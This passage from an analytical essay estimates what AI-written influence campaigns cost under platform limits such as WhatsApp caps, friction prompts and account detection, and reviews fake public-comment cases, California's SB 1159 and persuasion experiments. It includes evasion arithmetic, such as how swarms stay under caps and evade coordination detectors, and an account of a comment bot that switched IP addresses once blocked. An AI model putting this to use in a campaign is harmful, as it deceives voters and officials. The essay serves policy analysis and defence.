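There is also a theoretical argument for limiting forwards without reading the messages. *Learning through the Grapevine* (2018) models messages that can change each time somebody passes them on, by accident or on purpose. The longer the chain, the less likely the message is to still be true. In the model, a platform can improve the ratio of true to false messages by capping either the length of the chain or the number of people each person can forward to. If it can cap the length, it has no reason to cap the number of recipients. A chain of four or five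 steps worked best in networks where each person had up to ten contacts. WhatsApp's one-chat rule, which applies after about five forwards, comes fairly close to that. But the benefit depends on messages starting out true and getting distorted as people forward them. A propagandist's story is false from the start, so a short chain delivers it intact, and the cap reduces the spread of true and false stories alike.

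### Caps on messages to strangers

Forwarding limits don't restrict a sender who writes to strangers directly. To address this, Meta announced a test of a monthly cap on messages to people who haven't replied, but didn't say what the cap would be. According to 9to5Mac, three unanswered messages to someone the user met at a conference would all count towards the cap. Meta said it was meant for people and businesses that "blast messages" and shouldn't affect regular users.

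Since September 2026, WhatsApp has been gradually introducing a cap of 150 new chats a month for personal accounts, as El Pilón's *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?* reported. Existing chats don't count, and users who reach the cap can still use the rest of the app. The cap is meant to prevent spam and commercial use, according to Pulzo's *WhatsApp limita a 150 el número de chats nuevos* (2026), but it is too recent for its effect on either to be clear.

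A sending limit should matter more on WhatsApp than on X, because a WhatsApp account costs about ten times as much. A verification code costs $1.02 on average, so an account that lasts one month and opens 150 chats costs 0.68 cents per chat, which is enough to make the small-model campaign unprofitable. If the account lasts two months, the cost falls to 0.34 cents and the campaign is profitable again. Reaching a million strangers within a month would take 6,667 accounts, or about $6,800. An operator could probably afford to pay more per chat than this calculation allows, because the small-model estimate assumes that only one message in ten is seen, and people look at most of their private messages.

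A cap that counts only unanswered messages lets senders who get more replies contact more people, a weakness that AI makes worse. If a share r of strangers reply to an opening message, a cap of M unanswered messages lets a sender write to M/(1 − r) people. With a cap of 150, that is 153 people if 2% reply and 300 if half reply. An advertisement rarely gets an answer, but a harmless question, such as whether this is still the plumber's number, often does. A model can write the question and then hold the conversation.

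WhatsApp sets different limits for businesses that use its bulk-messaging software. Under Meta's *Messaging Limits*, a new business can message 250 people in 24 hours, not counting replies to customers who have recently written in. It can raise this to 2,000 by verifying its identity or by sending 2,000 well-received messages within 30 days. The limit then rises automatically to 10,000, then to 100,000, and is finally removed, provided that at each stage the business keeps its quality rating high and has used at least half of its current limit in the last seven days.

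Until October 2025 each phone number had its own limit, so a business with ten numbers could send ten times as much. Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits* describes the change to a single limit shared by all of a business's numbers. This removes the cheapest way around the cap, though an operator can still register more businesses. Like spam complaints, the quality rating works better against advertising than against persuasion.

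Meta has also combined a limit with a price. Nacinovich (2026), in *El nuevo límite que aplicará WhatsApp Business a los mensajes*, reported that WhatsApp Business would allow each number 1,000 free messages a month and charge for the rest. A shop that sends 30 a day would pay nothing, but an operator with 100 numbers would also get 100,000 free messages a month.

### Asking people to pause before sharing

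A platform can slow sharing without capping it, by making users answer a question or wait before a post goes out. In several experiments, small interruptions of this kind improved what people shared. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, review a number of them:

- People who had to explain why a headline was true or false were less willing to share false ones than a control group.
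- People who rated the accuracy of one headline before scrolling through an artificial news feed went on to share better-quality stories.
- Twitter ran a randomised trial that asked users to review replies containing harmful language before posting them, with promising results.
- Twitter also tried making people add a comment before they could repost, with limited success.

The two main experiments took place outside any real platform, and participants knew they were being studied. Platforms publish little about how they test their own changes. The Prosocial Design Network, which collects research on platform design, puts the number of papers on misinformation at more than 250, but it concentrates on a much smaller set of studies that test changes platforms could reasonably make, or that test changes on real users.

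Jahn and colleagues wanted to know whether the interruption itself helps or whether people have to learn something from it. They built a simulated social network, and a version of the study appeared in the journal *npj Complexity* in 2025. Each simulated user has a feed of limited length and follows other users. It works like this:

1. At each step some users become active. Half the time an active user posts something new, and otherwise the user tries to share a post from the feed.
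2. A user who tries to share gets stopped with probability f, because a prompt has made the user reconsider or the user has failed a quiz.
3. A user who isn't stopped usually shares the most engaging posts. How engaging a post is has no connection with its quality.
4. A user who has met the prompt before may have learned from it, with probability ℓ, and then chooses by quality instead.

Without learning, the prompts reduced the number of posts but left average quality unchanged, because they stop good and bad posts equally often. With f at 0.1, average quality rose to 0.41 when users learned half the time. When they always learned, it reached 0.47, more than a third higher than without prompts. At that setting, the prompts block only about one action in twenty.

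More frequent prompts didn't raise quality further, because people who have learned to recognise good posts can't share them if the platform keeps stopping people from sharing. The prompts also only slightly strengthened the link between a post's quality and its popularity. The highest value was 0.139, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the best posts are always the most shared.

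The gain depends on the assumption that a prompt teaches people to judge quality, which the simulation can't test. Jahn and colleagues propose a field experiment in which users answer short quizzes about a platform's rules before they share or like a post. The University of Copenhagen (November 2025) described a real-world test as the next step. In *The case against efficiency*, Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for slowing users down, because they think platforms sacrifice trust and reflection for engagement.

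These measures are unlikely to change how a campaign's own accounts behave, because a model can answer a quiz about community standards and an accuracy reminder doesn't alter its instructions. Like forwarding limits, prompts act on the real people who might pass the campaign's posts on. If those people become more selective about what they share, the campaign loses free distribution and pays more to reach each reader.

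Platforms can also limit how many people see an account's posts. Facebook reduces the reach of accounts that repeatedly share false claims. Jahn and colleagues report that engagement with these accounts fell at first, but that their owners could make up for it by posting more and gaining followers. Owners could also get the restriction lifted by deleting the posts that fact-checkers had flagged.

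### Accounts that stay under the limit

Per-account limits worked reasonably well against older bots, which posted the same text hundreds of times. Operators could spread the posts over more accounts, but the repetition exposed the accounts unless somebody wrote a different version for each one. AI models can now write those versions for almost nothing.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a threat that could come next. A swarm is a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different tones, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. One operator might run thousands of these accounts. Some could join a fishing forum months before an election and talk mostly about fishing.

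Detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, such as repeatedly posting the same links within seconds of each other. Accounts with their own slang, photographs and daily routines don't produce that pattern. Like the University of Southern California researchers, Schroeder and colleagues suggest looking for unconnected accounts that converge on one narrative, but they expect operators to respond by imitating genuine grassroots movements.

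A strict cap may even help the operator avoid detection. It forces a campaign to spread its posts across many accounts, and an account that posts once a day gives a detector only 30 posts a month to judge. The extra accounts leave other traces, since the operator has to buy phone numbers for them and connect them to the internet, but the platform has to look for those separately.

Giving accounts a long memory makes each message more expensive. The small-model price in the opening section implies about ten cents per million tokens read. If an account rereads 20,000 tokens of its own history before each reply, the reply costs about 0.23 cents, six times as much as before. A ten-cent account that delivers 50 messages adds 0.2 cents per message, for a total of 0.43 cents, just under the half-cent break-even cost. At 25 messages per account, the total is 0.63 cents and the campaign loses money.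 So when a platform removes a swarm's accounts quickly, the operator loses both the accounts and the history that made them convincing.

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and distinguish what has happened from what they project. No published measurement seems to show a swarm with all five of their features operating under a platform's limits. The closest case is the network that Linvill and Warren found on X, whose accounts posted less than once a day on average, too rarely to be affected by any cap that users would tolerate. An account can stay under a limit by posting rarely, but it still has to find readers, and the accounts that Linvill traced from X's alleged Chinese bot farm got no engagement.

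The main disagreement is whether swarms would find more readers than older operations. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of this to the cost and slow pace of human staff, who couldn't test thousands of variations or talk to everyone. If that is right, AI removes the obstacle. But posts from strangers may rarely change anyone's mind, in which case a thousand more strangers would make little difference. Language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations, which supports Schroeder and colleagues, but the participants had agreed to talk, whereas people on X can scroll past.

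A swarm may not need to persuade anybody directly, because people judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think. A few hundred apparently independent accounts can therefore make a fringe view look popular. A swarm can also harass a journalist while keeping every account far below its sending limit, for example by having a thousand accounts each send one insulting message. A cap on how many strangers can write to one person in a day would address this better than a cap on senders, but it would also block messages of support if a thousand readers wrote at once.

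### Honest senders under a cap

Most people would probably never reach a limit of 150 new chats a month, but it would affect those whose work or cause involves contacting strangers. A volunteer who wanted to message 300 neighbours about a planned road would have to stop halfway and wait for the next month, or ask a second volunteer to help. A campaign with 6,667 accounts could still start about a million new chats a month.

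Delay also hurts activists more than it hurts many propagandists. A call to join a demonstration tomorrow is useless the day after, while a conspiracy theory can circulate for years. When WhatsApp introduced the one-chat rule, it acknowledged that people had been using the app to organise public shows of support for health workers, and that many forwarded messages were useful or funny. The rule slowed those messages as much as the rumours. Detection can also mistake a movement's supporters for bots, because real movements often grow in sudden bursts that look coordinated. Schroeder and colleagues warn that opponents can use such false accusations to discredit people.

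A small organisation that uses WhatsApp's business software can at first message 250 people a day, so the tenants' group would need 20 days to write to all 5,000 members. Verifying its identity would raise the limit enough to cut that to three days. A group that can't safely give Meta its documents, or an attacker willing to wait, can get the same higher limit by sending 2,000 well-received messages, which takes at least eight days at 250 a day.

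These limits suit emergency services badly. A flood-warning service sends almost nothing for years and then needs to reach a whole town within an hour. Meta raises a business's limit above 2,000 people a day only if the business has used at least half its allowance in the past week, which such a service normally won't have done. At that limit, warning a town of 20,000 would take ten days unless Meta made an exception. During the pandemic, WhatsApp worked directly with more than 20 national health ministries, and they and other health bodies sent hundreds of millions of messages to people who had asked for information. A ministry can negotiate an arrangement like that in advance, but a residents' group that watches the river can't, so it has to rely on people forwarding its warning, under the same limits that apply to rumours.

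## Public consultations: when writing the letter was the cost

Platforms and phone companies raise the cost of sending to keep messages out, but officials who consult the public want to hear from people and have long treated the effort of writing a letter as evidence. Someone who spends an evening on a letter about a gas pipeline probably cares a good deal about the pipeline. This is costly signalling, in which an action reveals what a person thinks because people who thought otherwise wouldn't have gone to the trouble.

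Let e be the effort of writing a letter and b the value to the writer of the official knowing their view. People write only if b > e, so 500 letters show that b was greater than e for at least 500 people. Differences between the letters strengthen this evidence, because composing a letter takes more effort than signing a printed card. If a letter takes half an hour and the writer's time is worth $15 an hour, 20,000 letters represent $150,000 of effort. A small model can now write 20,000 different letters for about $4. With e that low, a letter is almost no evidence of how large b is, even though the rules of the consultation haven't changed.

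Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement assumes "some friction, some effort, needed to demonstrate your opinion". If AI removes that effort, he says, a mayor no longer knows what matters to people.

### Twenty-two million comments

A 1946 law requires American federal agencies to invite such letters. An agency that proposes a rule must publish it, take comments for at least 30 days and consider every relevant one. It can lawfully adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, but having many supportive comments is useful to officials who have already made up their minds.

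In 2017 the FCC asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or charge extra for particular websites. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on the repeal |
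|---|---|---|
| Companies working for the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against |
| An unidentified group, many with foreign addresses | More than 1.6 million | Against |

The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its share, or 49 cents a comment, slightly more than Musser's estimate for writing a propaganda post by hand. The money was meant to recruit real supporters. The group hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers, to attract them with advertisements and prizes such as gift cards. Nearly all of these companies skipped the recruiting and made up the responses. They copied names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had agreed, and one company used details that thieves had stolen and posted online. So faking a comment cost the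 lead generators much less than 49 cents. The teenager used a script to submit nearly as many comments without an industry budget.

According to the industry's internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The FCC approved the repeal by three votes to two in December 2017.

Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* cites text analyses that found only about 800,000 comments likely to be unique and authentic, and estimates that more than 99% of those opposed the repeal. People who write their own comments aren't a random sample of Americans, but their near-unanimous opposition became visible only after analysts had removed the copies. The same analyses counted 17 million comments for the repeal and five million against, which can't be right if the Attorney General's office correctly attributed more than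 nine million fakes to the side against.

### What the fakers paid

Three companies responsible for about 5.4 million of the comments agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties. Three others agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The penalties come to about 59 cents for each of the industry's 8.5 million comments, a little more than the industry had spent on them.

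The average overstates the deterrent, because the payments also covered other campaigns. The investigators found that lead generators from the net-neutrality campaign had also produced more than a million fake comments on other proposed rules and over 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. One, LCX, invented the responses behind some 900,000 comments to two federal environmental and energy agencies. Another, Lead ID, made up 1.5 million responses on net neutrality and more than half a million in other campaigns. It paid $30,000, or about 1.5 cents per response.

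The broadband companies paid no penalty. The Attorney General's office criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs, but found no evidence that the companies had "direct knowledge of fraud". A company in that position has little reason to check whether the supporters its contractors claim to have recruited are real.

The fakes were easy to recognise, at least afterwards. In one campaign of 1.3 million comments, the software built sentences from interchangeable phrases, such as "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to". A sentence with eight such slots and three options for each has 3^8, or 6,561, versions, all with the same structure. Only 6% of all the comments in the consultation were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Software could already produce comments in bulk in 2017, but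 varying them still took some effort, which language models have since removed.

### A thousand comments from a laptop

Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard undergraduate, had been helping advocates gather real comments, which meant "spending a lot of time and energy", Weiss told the Harvard Gazette in *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020). In October 2019 Weiss tested how easily a machine could do the same job, on a federal consultation about Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

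1. Weiss took 18,896 comments from earlier consultations on similar plans in 17 states and replaced the local names with Idaho ones.
2. Weiss used them to train the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year, which then wrote 179,034 comments.
3. Weiss read 2,082 of these and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.
4. A program on an old laptop opened the comment form, pasted in a comment, pressed the button, waited a random time and started again.

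The program submitted all 1,001 comments in just over four days, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 the agency received. After 897 submissions, something began to block the laptop's internet address, and the program sent the rest through 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss told the agency about the program's comments on the first working day after the consultation closed, and the agency withdrew them.

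Weiss then asked people recruited online to tell the machine-written comments from the human ones. The 108 who passed a preliminary test were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They mostly guessed "human", so they correctly identified about 67% of the human comments and 31% of the machine's. One real commenter had apparently left the words "Insert Comment Here" at the start of an advocacy group's template, and 71% of respondents thought a bot had written that comment. An official who tried to discard machine-written comments by eye would probably have discarded some from people who had used a template.

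The test has limits because the respondents saw comments one at a time, whereas agency staff see hundreds together and might notice patterns, and because Weiss had already rejected about half of the model's drafts. Reading the drafts at the respondents' pace of 13.5 seconds each would take about eight hours, which is most of the labour in a project that cost under $100. Later models make this screening unnecessary.

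Some of the comments contained legal arguments like those opponents had used to defeat work requirements in court. Others described invented lives, such as that of a social worker with 35 years' experience in Idaho. Courts had blocked federal approval of similar plans in three states after officials failed to consider such objections, so a fake comment raising one could affect a lawsuit as well as the tally of comments.

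### Letters to 7,200 legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether politicians respond differently to machine-written letters. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then had GPT-3 write more using those as examples. They sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies, assuming that a busy office wouldn't answer an obviously robotic letter.

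| Issue | Reply rate for machine-written letters compared with students' letters |
|---|---|
| Gun control, health policy | Virtually the same |
| Education | Higher, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Lower, by about four points |
| All issues | Lower, by about two points |

A reply shows that someone in the office thought the letter worth answering, but not that anyone read it closely or that the legislator changed their mind. The comparison also leaves out letters from concerned constituents. The students wrote to order, on both sides of each issue, so their letters were no better evidence of a constituent's concern than the model's. Legislators answered both kinds at similar rates. The difference was the effort, since students have to write each letter and a model can produce any number.

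Some of the legislators later explained what had made them suspicious, such as an email that introduced Rebecca Johnson as "a single father". Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for details about the district, which the letters lacked, but a current model can add those if someone gives it a list of streets and schools.

### Names without consent

Recent campaigns have used software that helps people write to officials, and the main dispute is over whether those people knew messages were being sent in their names. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted seven to five to reject rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments.

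A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but wouldn't say who had paid for it or how much. It isn't clear whether AI wrote any of the emails. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI for this campaign but confirmed that the company offers such tools to clients. He says CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in its database. If so, about one in 25 agreed to send a message.

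The evidence on consent is stronger, though there is little of it. The district's staff contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of those said they knew nothing about the email. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of senders who hadn't agreed could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may not have been a random sample, because people who discover that somebody has used their name have more reason to reply than people who sent a message and forgot about it.

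Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the district's spokeswoman couldn't say whether they had. The board also faced opposition from nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups, by Klink's count, and the local US Attorney had threatened to sue if it restricted gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many objected to the cost. Two members voting the other way would have reversed the result, so even a weak influence from the emails could have mattered, but nobody can separate it from the other pressures.

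In the San Francisco Bay Area, a group organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association, used another platform, Speak4, to email board members of the regional air district about similar rules, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Sierra Club (2026), which supports such rules, pointed out that the emails went privately to board members, so the public couldn't see them. A watchdog obtained 85 of the emails through a records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten had been sent in the names of people who hadn't agreed, including Anthony Clewis, who said, "This was forged."

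Ten of 85 is about 12%, and the true share may be higher. The board went ahead with its water-heater rules in May 2026, according to the campaign group Evergreen Action's statement *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026). The forgeries were public knowledge by then. North Carolina officials also reported that constituents denied sending messages in gas infrastructure disputes involving CiviClick, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026).

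These decisions involve enough money that an industry could have paid for hand-written letters. The Southern California rules covered about ten million appliances, with fees starting at $50 or $100. If owners replaced only a tenth of them with new gas models, the fees would come to at least $50 million. By comparison, $150,000 for 20,000 hand-written letters is cheap. A rich sender could always buy the text, but it also had to find 20,000 people willing to sign it, or use their names without asking.

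### California's new law

Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, became law on 30 September 2026 after passing its final votes 74 to 0 and 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). It specifies that AI systems aren't "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rule-making. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to help them take part, provided the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

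The ban on false representation covers only AI, so it wouldn't have applied to the companies that faked comments in 2017 by copying names into templates. If Clevinger is right that the Southern California emails involved no AI, it wouldn't have applied to them either, though other laws might have. The section that creates the ban sets no penalty. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that another California statute requires AI companies to provide. But those tools identify audio, images and video, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), so they would be of little use against emails. A detector that did work on text would flag letters from people who had used AI to polish their own opinions, and would miss a forged letter that a person wrote.

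Two groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people can speak at local meetings in California under an alias, and that advocates legitimately send thousands of comments. To tell these comments from fakes, officials would have to investigate the senders. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient commenter to be an AI. The committee's analysts noted that no agency treated AI as a person, so the bill's effect was unclear.

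### Checking who sent a comment

Agencies can also change how they collect comments. The next table applies the earlier prices to a campaign that wants 20,000 fake ones.

| Remedy | Cost to the campaign | Anonymous comments | Comments written with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA on the form | About $20 | Still possible | May block disabled people and AI assistants |
| Code sent to an American phone | About $5,200 | The agency holds a phone number | Still possible for anyone with a phone |
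| Asking a sample of senders to confirm | Risk of exposure | The agency needs a contact address | Still possible |
| Weighing arguments and ignoring numbers | Nothing, but volume no longer helps | Still possible | Still possible |
| Counting only people who attend a hearing | About $1.2 million, at $60 a person | Possible under an alias, but not unseen | Only for people who can attend |
| Polling a random sample of residents | No number of fake comments affects the result | Only the pollster knows the names | Still possible |

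Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs as a quick first step in 2019, when they would have given a careless attacker some trouble. Weiss also proposed the phone code, partly because it leaves investigators a trail. At 26 cents a code, it would have added $2.2 million to the broadband industry's campaign, raising its spending by about half. For 20,000 comments on a rule worth tens of millions, the cost is trivial. A code also doesn't show that the person holding the phone is the person named on the comment, and comments filed under other people's names were the problem in 2017.

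The Southern California district has considered requiring human verification for every comment. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, warned in Planning Magazine that people may not comment if they fear their data will leak, and suggested asking only for a ZIP code. That would be easier for residents but would not stop a lead generator, which already holds ZIP codes for everyone on its list. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at Berkeley, suggested checking who people are and then letting them comment anonymously. A personhood credential could do this without giving the agency a name, once enough people had one. Until then, the agency has to keep a record of who commented, and a tenant who wants to complain about a landlord on the city council has to trust the agency to keep it private.

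Confirming a sample puts much less of the burden on honest people. If a share f of the comments are forged, the chance that n random senders all confirm theirs is

(1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the comments were forged, 30 replies would reveal at least one forgery 96% of the time. If only one sender in 35 answers, as in Southern California, the agency has to contact about 1,050 people, which would take staff a few days. The other 18,950 commenters don't have to do anything. The check works only if the messages reach the people named. A campaign that supplies its own email addresses can confirm its own forgeries, so the agency would have to write to some senders at an address from another source, such as the electoral roll. The check also takes time. At a hearing on SB 1159 that CalMatters transcribed, Cabaldon described a city of under 10,000 people getting 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before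 a meeting. Such a city would need an earlier deadline for comments.

### Counting less, or asking different people

An agency doesn't need to know who sent a comment if it gives no weight to how many people make the same point. Federal agencies are already supposed to work roughly like this, since they must answer significant points however many people raise them, and may disregard duplicates. Comments can then be anonymous or written with help, because an argument is as good whoever wrote it. AI can even improve the arguments. A British service called Objector searches planning applications for grounds for objection and drafts letters and speeches for neighbours. The couple behind it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. Those hours showed how much they cared, but the time required also kept out neighbours who cared as much and had less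 to spare.

Officials who ignore how many comments each side sends still have to read them all. At two minutes each, 20,000 comments take 667 hours, and software can't shorten the job by removing duplicates if every comment is different. Personal testimony also matters more when numbers are ignored, and a model can generate fake testimony, as Weiss's social worker shows. Elected board members may not be willing to ignore numbers, because the people who write in also vote. Both sides know this. While the industry's emails were arriving in Southern California, Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators* was urging the environmental group's supporters to write too.

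Kreps and Kriner suggested that politicians rely more on town meetings and polls. Attending a meeting still takes an evening, so a full room is still a sign that people made an effort. But a campaign could buy a modest crowd, since paying 250 people $60 each to attend would cost $15,000. Meetings also exclude many of the people who gained most when comments moved online. Hickler lists people with caring responsibilities, shift work, disabilities or difficulty getting about. Letting them join by video helps, but Cabaldon has warned that AI can impersonate participants on video calls.

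A poll is the hardest of these to flood, because the agency chooses whom to ask. A random sample of 1,000 residents measures opinion to within about three percentage points, and 20,000 emails don't change who is in it. Small towns may not be able to afford one, though. Unlike letter writers, most people in a poll have made no effort and may never have thought about the question, so their answers show how many people lean each way but not how much they care. A poll can also miss the people a decision affects most. If 200 people live beside a proposed pipeline in a county of 200,000, a sample of 1,000 will on average include one of them.

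## What a persuasion campaign would pay with each barrier in place

In the opening section, the small-model campaign's half-cent break-even cost was based on invented numbers. Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of what the real numbers might be.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people to compare chatbots with ordinary campaign material. In one, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about five points higher a month later. The other experiment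 tested a newer model on three issues against real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot again did about as well.

The participants had agreed to watch or chat, but a real campaign has to find people who will. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the cost of reaching one person and divided it by the lasting effect on that person.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
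|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, with Meta advertisements to find people | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, with Meta advertisements and a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The comparison favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues kept the chatbot's full experimental effect but cut the effect of advertisements to 1% of its experimental size, because people at home pay less attention. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. The price of five cents per viewing is also at the high end. It came from campaign professionals describing the 2024 election, while Google's own figures were between 0.3 and 0.8 cents.

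Nobody should pay $100 to persuade a voter whom an advertisement can persuade for $7, so a value of $100 per persuaded voter is generous for a sender who can buy advertisements. It may be reasonable for a foreign government that has to hide its involvement.

### Why exposure is the scarce input

Each chat cost $3.68, of which five cents paid for the model and the rest for someone's attention. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1 for a chat, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that the same advertisement would win about 57,000 votes if it reached 130 million American adults.

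*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a sender usually gains more from a bigger audience than from better writing. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

The best test of this took place outside a survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service like ChatGPT and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some of the assistants to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable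 from zero. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, the open argument would have shifted 21 people in 100, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion about one.

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Their assistant had a captive audience and paid nothing for delivery, so cheap sending alone doesn't produce persuasion.

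### How much a conversation changes, and for how long

When people do agree to talk, models persuade well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes a study in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies the message moved people by about seven points.

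Newer models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. The 2025 experiments found no such gap. If the lasting effect has grown in proportion, a chat with a paid survey participant would now cost about $31 per persuaded voter instead of $48.

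Models also persuade better than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched them against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had eight paid hours to prepare. The models moved people 4.6 points further. Their advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. Social media posts are shorter still, so most of this advantage probably disappears in mass posting.

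The effects fade. In that study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. If the lasting effect were 1.9 points, the cheapest conversation in Chen and colleagues' table would cost about $126 per persuaded voter instead of $48. A campaign therefore gets more for its money by persuading people shortly before the vote.

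Getting people to act may be easier than changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that a conversation of about seven minutes made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was mostly among people who already supported the cause. This study and the debating study both paid their participants, and the researchers doubted that campaigns could easily get the same engagement elsewhere.

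### A budget for 10,000 accounts

Most influence operations post to strangers who haven't agreed to a conversation. The opening section's rule still applies to them, except that a post can have many viewers, so n, the average number of people who see it, replaces s, the chance that one recipient does. A post is worth sending if

n × q × v > c

If one exposure in 10,000 persuades a voter (q), a persuaded voter is worth $100 to the campaign (v) and each post has one viewer (n), the campaign breaks even at a cost of one cent per post. That is about 1,270 times what Storm's pharmacy spam earned per email.

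The experiments allow a rough check on the figure of one in 10,000. A 200-word message moved people by about seven points. If 1% of that effect survives outside the survey, as Chen and colleagues assumed for advertisements, and 15% of what survives lasts for several months, as in the debating study, the lasting effect is 0.01 points, or one person in 10,000. With the median expert's 14% in place of 1%, it is about one in 700. This calculation treats a one-point rise in average agreement as one person in 100 changing sides, and it applies evidence about advertisements and conversations to posts. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

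Suppose a campaign has 10,000 accounts and each one posts 50 times before the platform removes it. The campaign makes 500,000 posts and persuades 50 people, which is worth $5,000 to the sender. The other assumptions are:

- Text costs 0.037 cents a post, using a small model with some reading and reasoning and no human checks. The total is $185.
- Each barrier works alone, and accounts are otherwise free.
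- The campaign pays two cents for a CAPTCHA at sign-up, the top of the range for hired labour, or 0.1 cents each if it has to solve one for every post and buys solutions at the lowest bulk price.
- A phone code costs $0.10 for a British number or $4.93 for a Japanese one, and each number serves one account.
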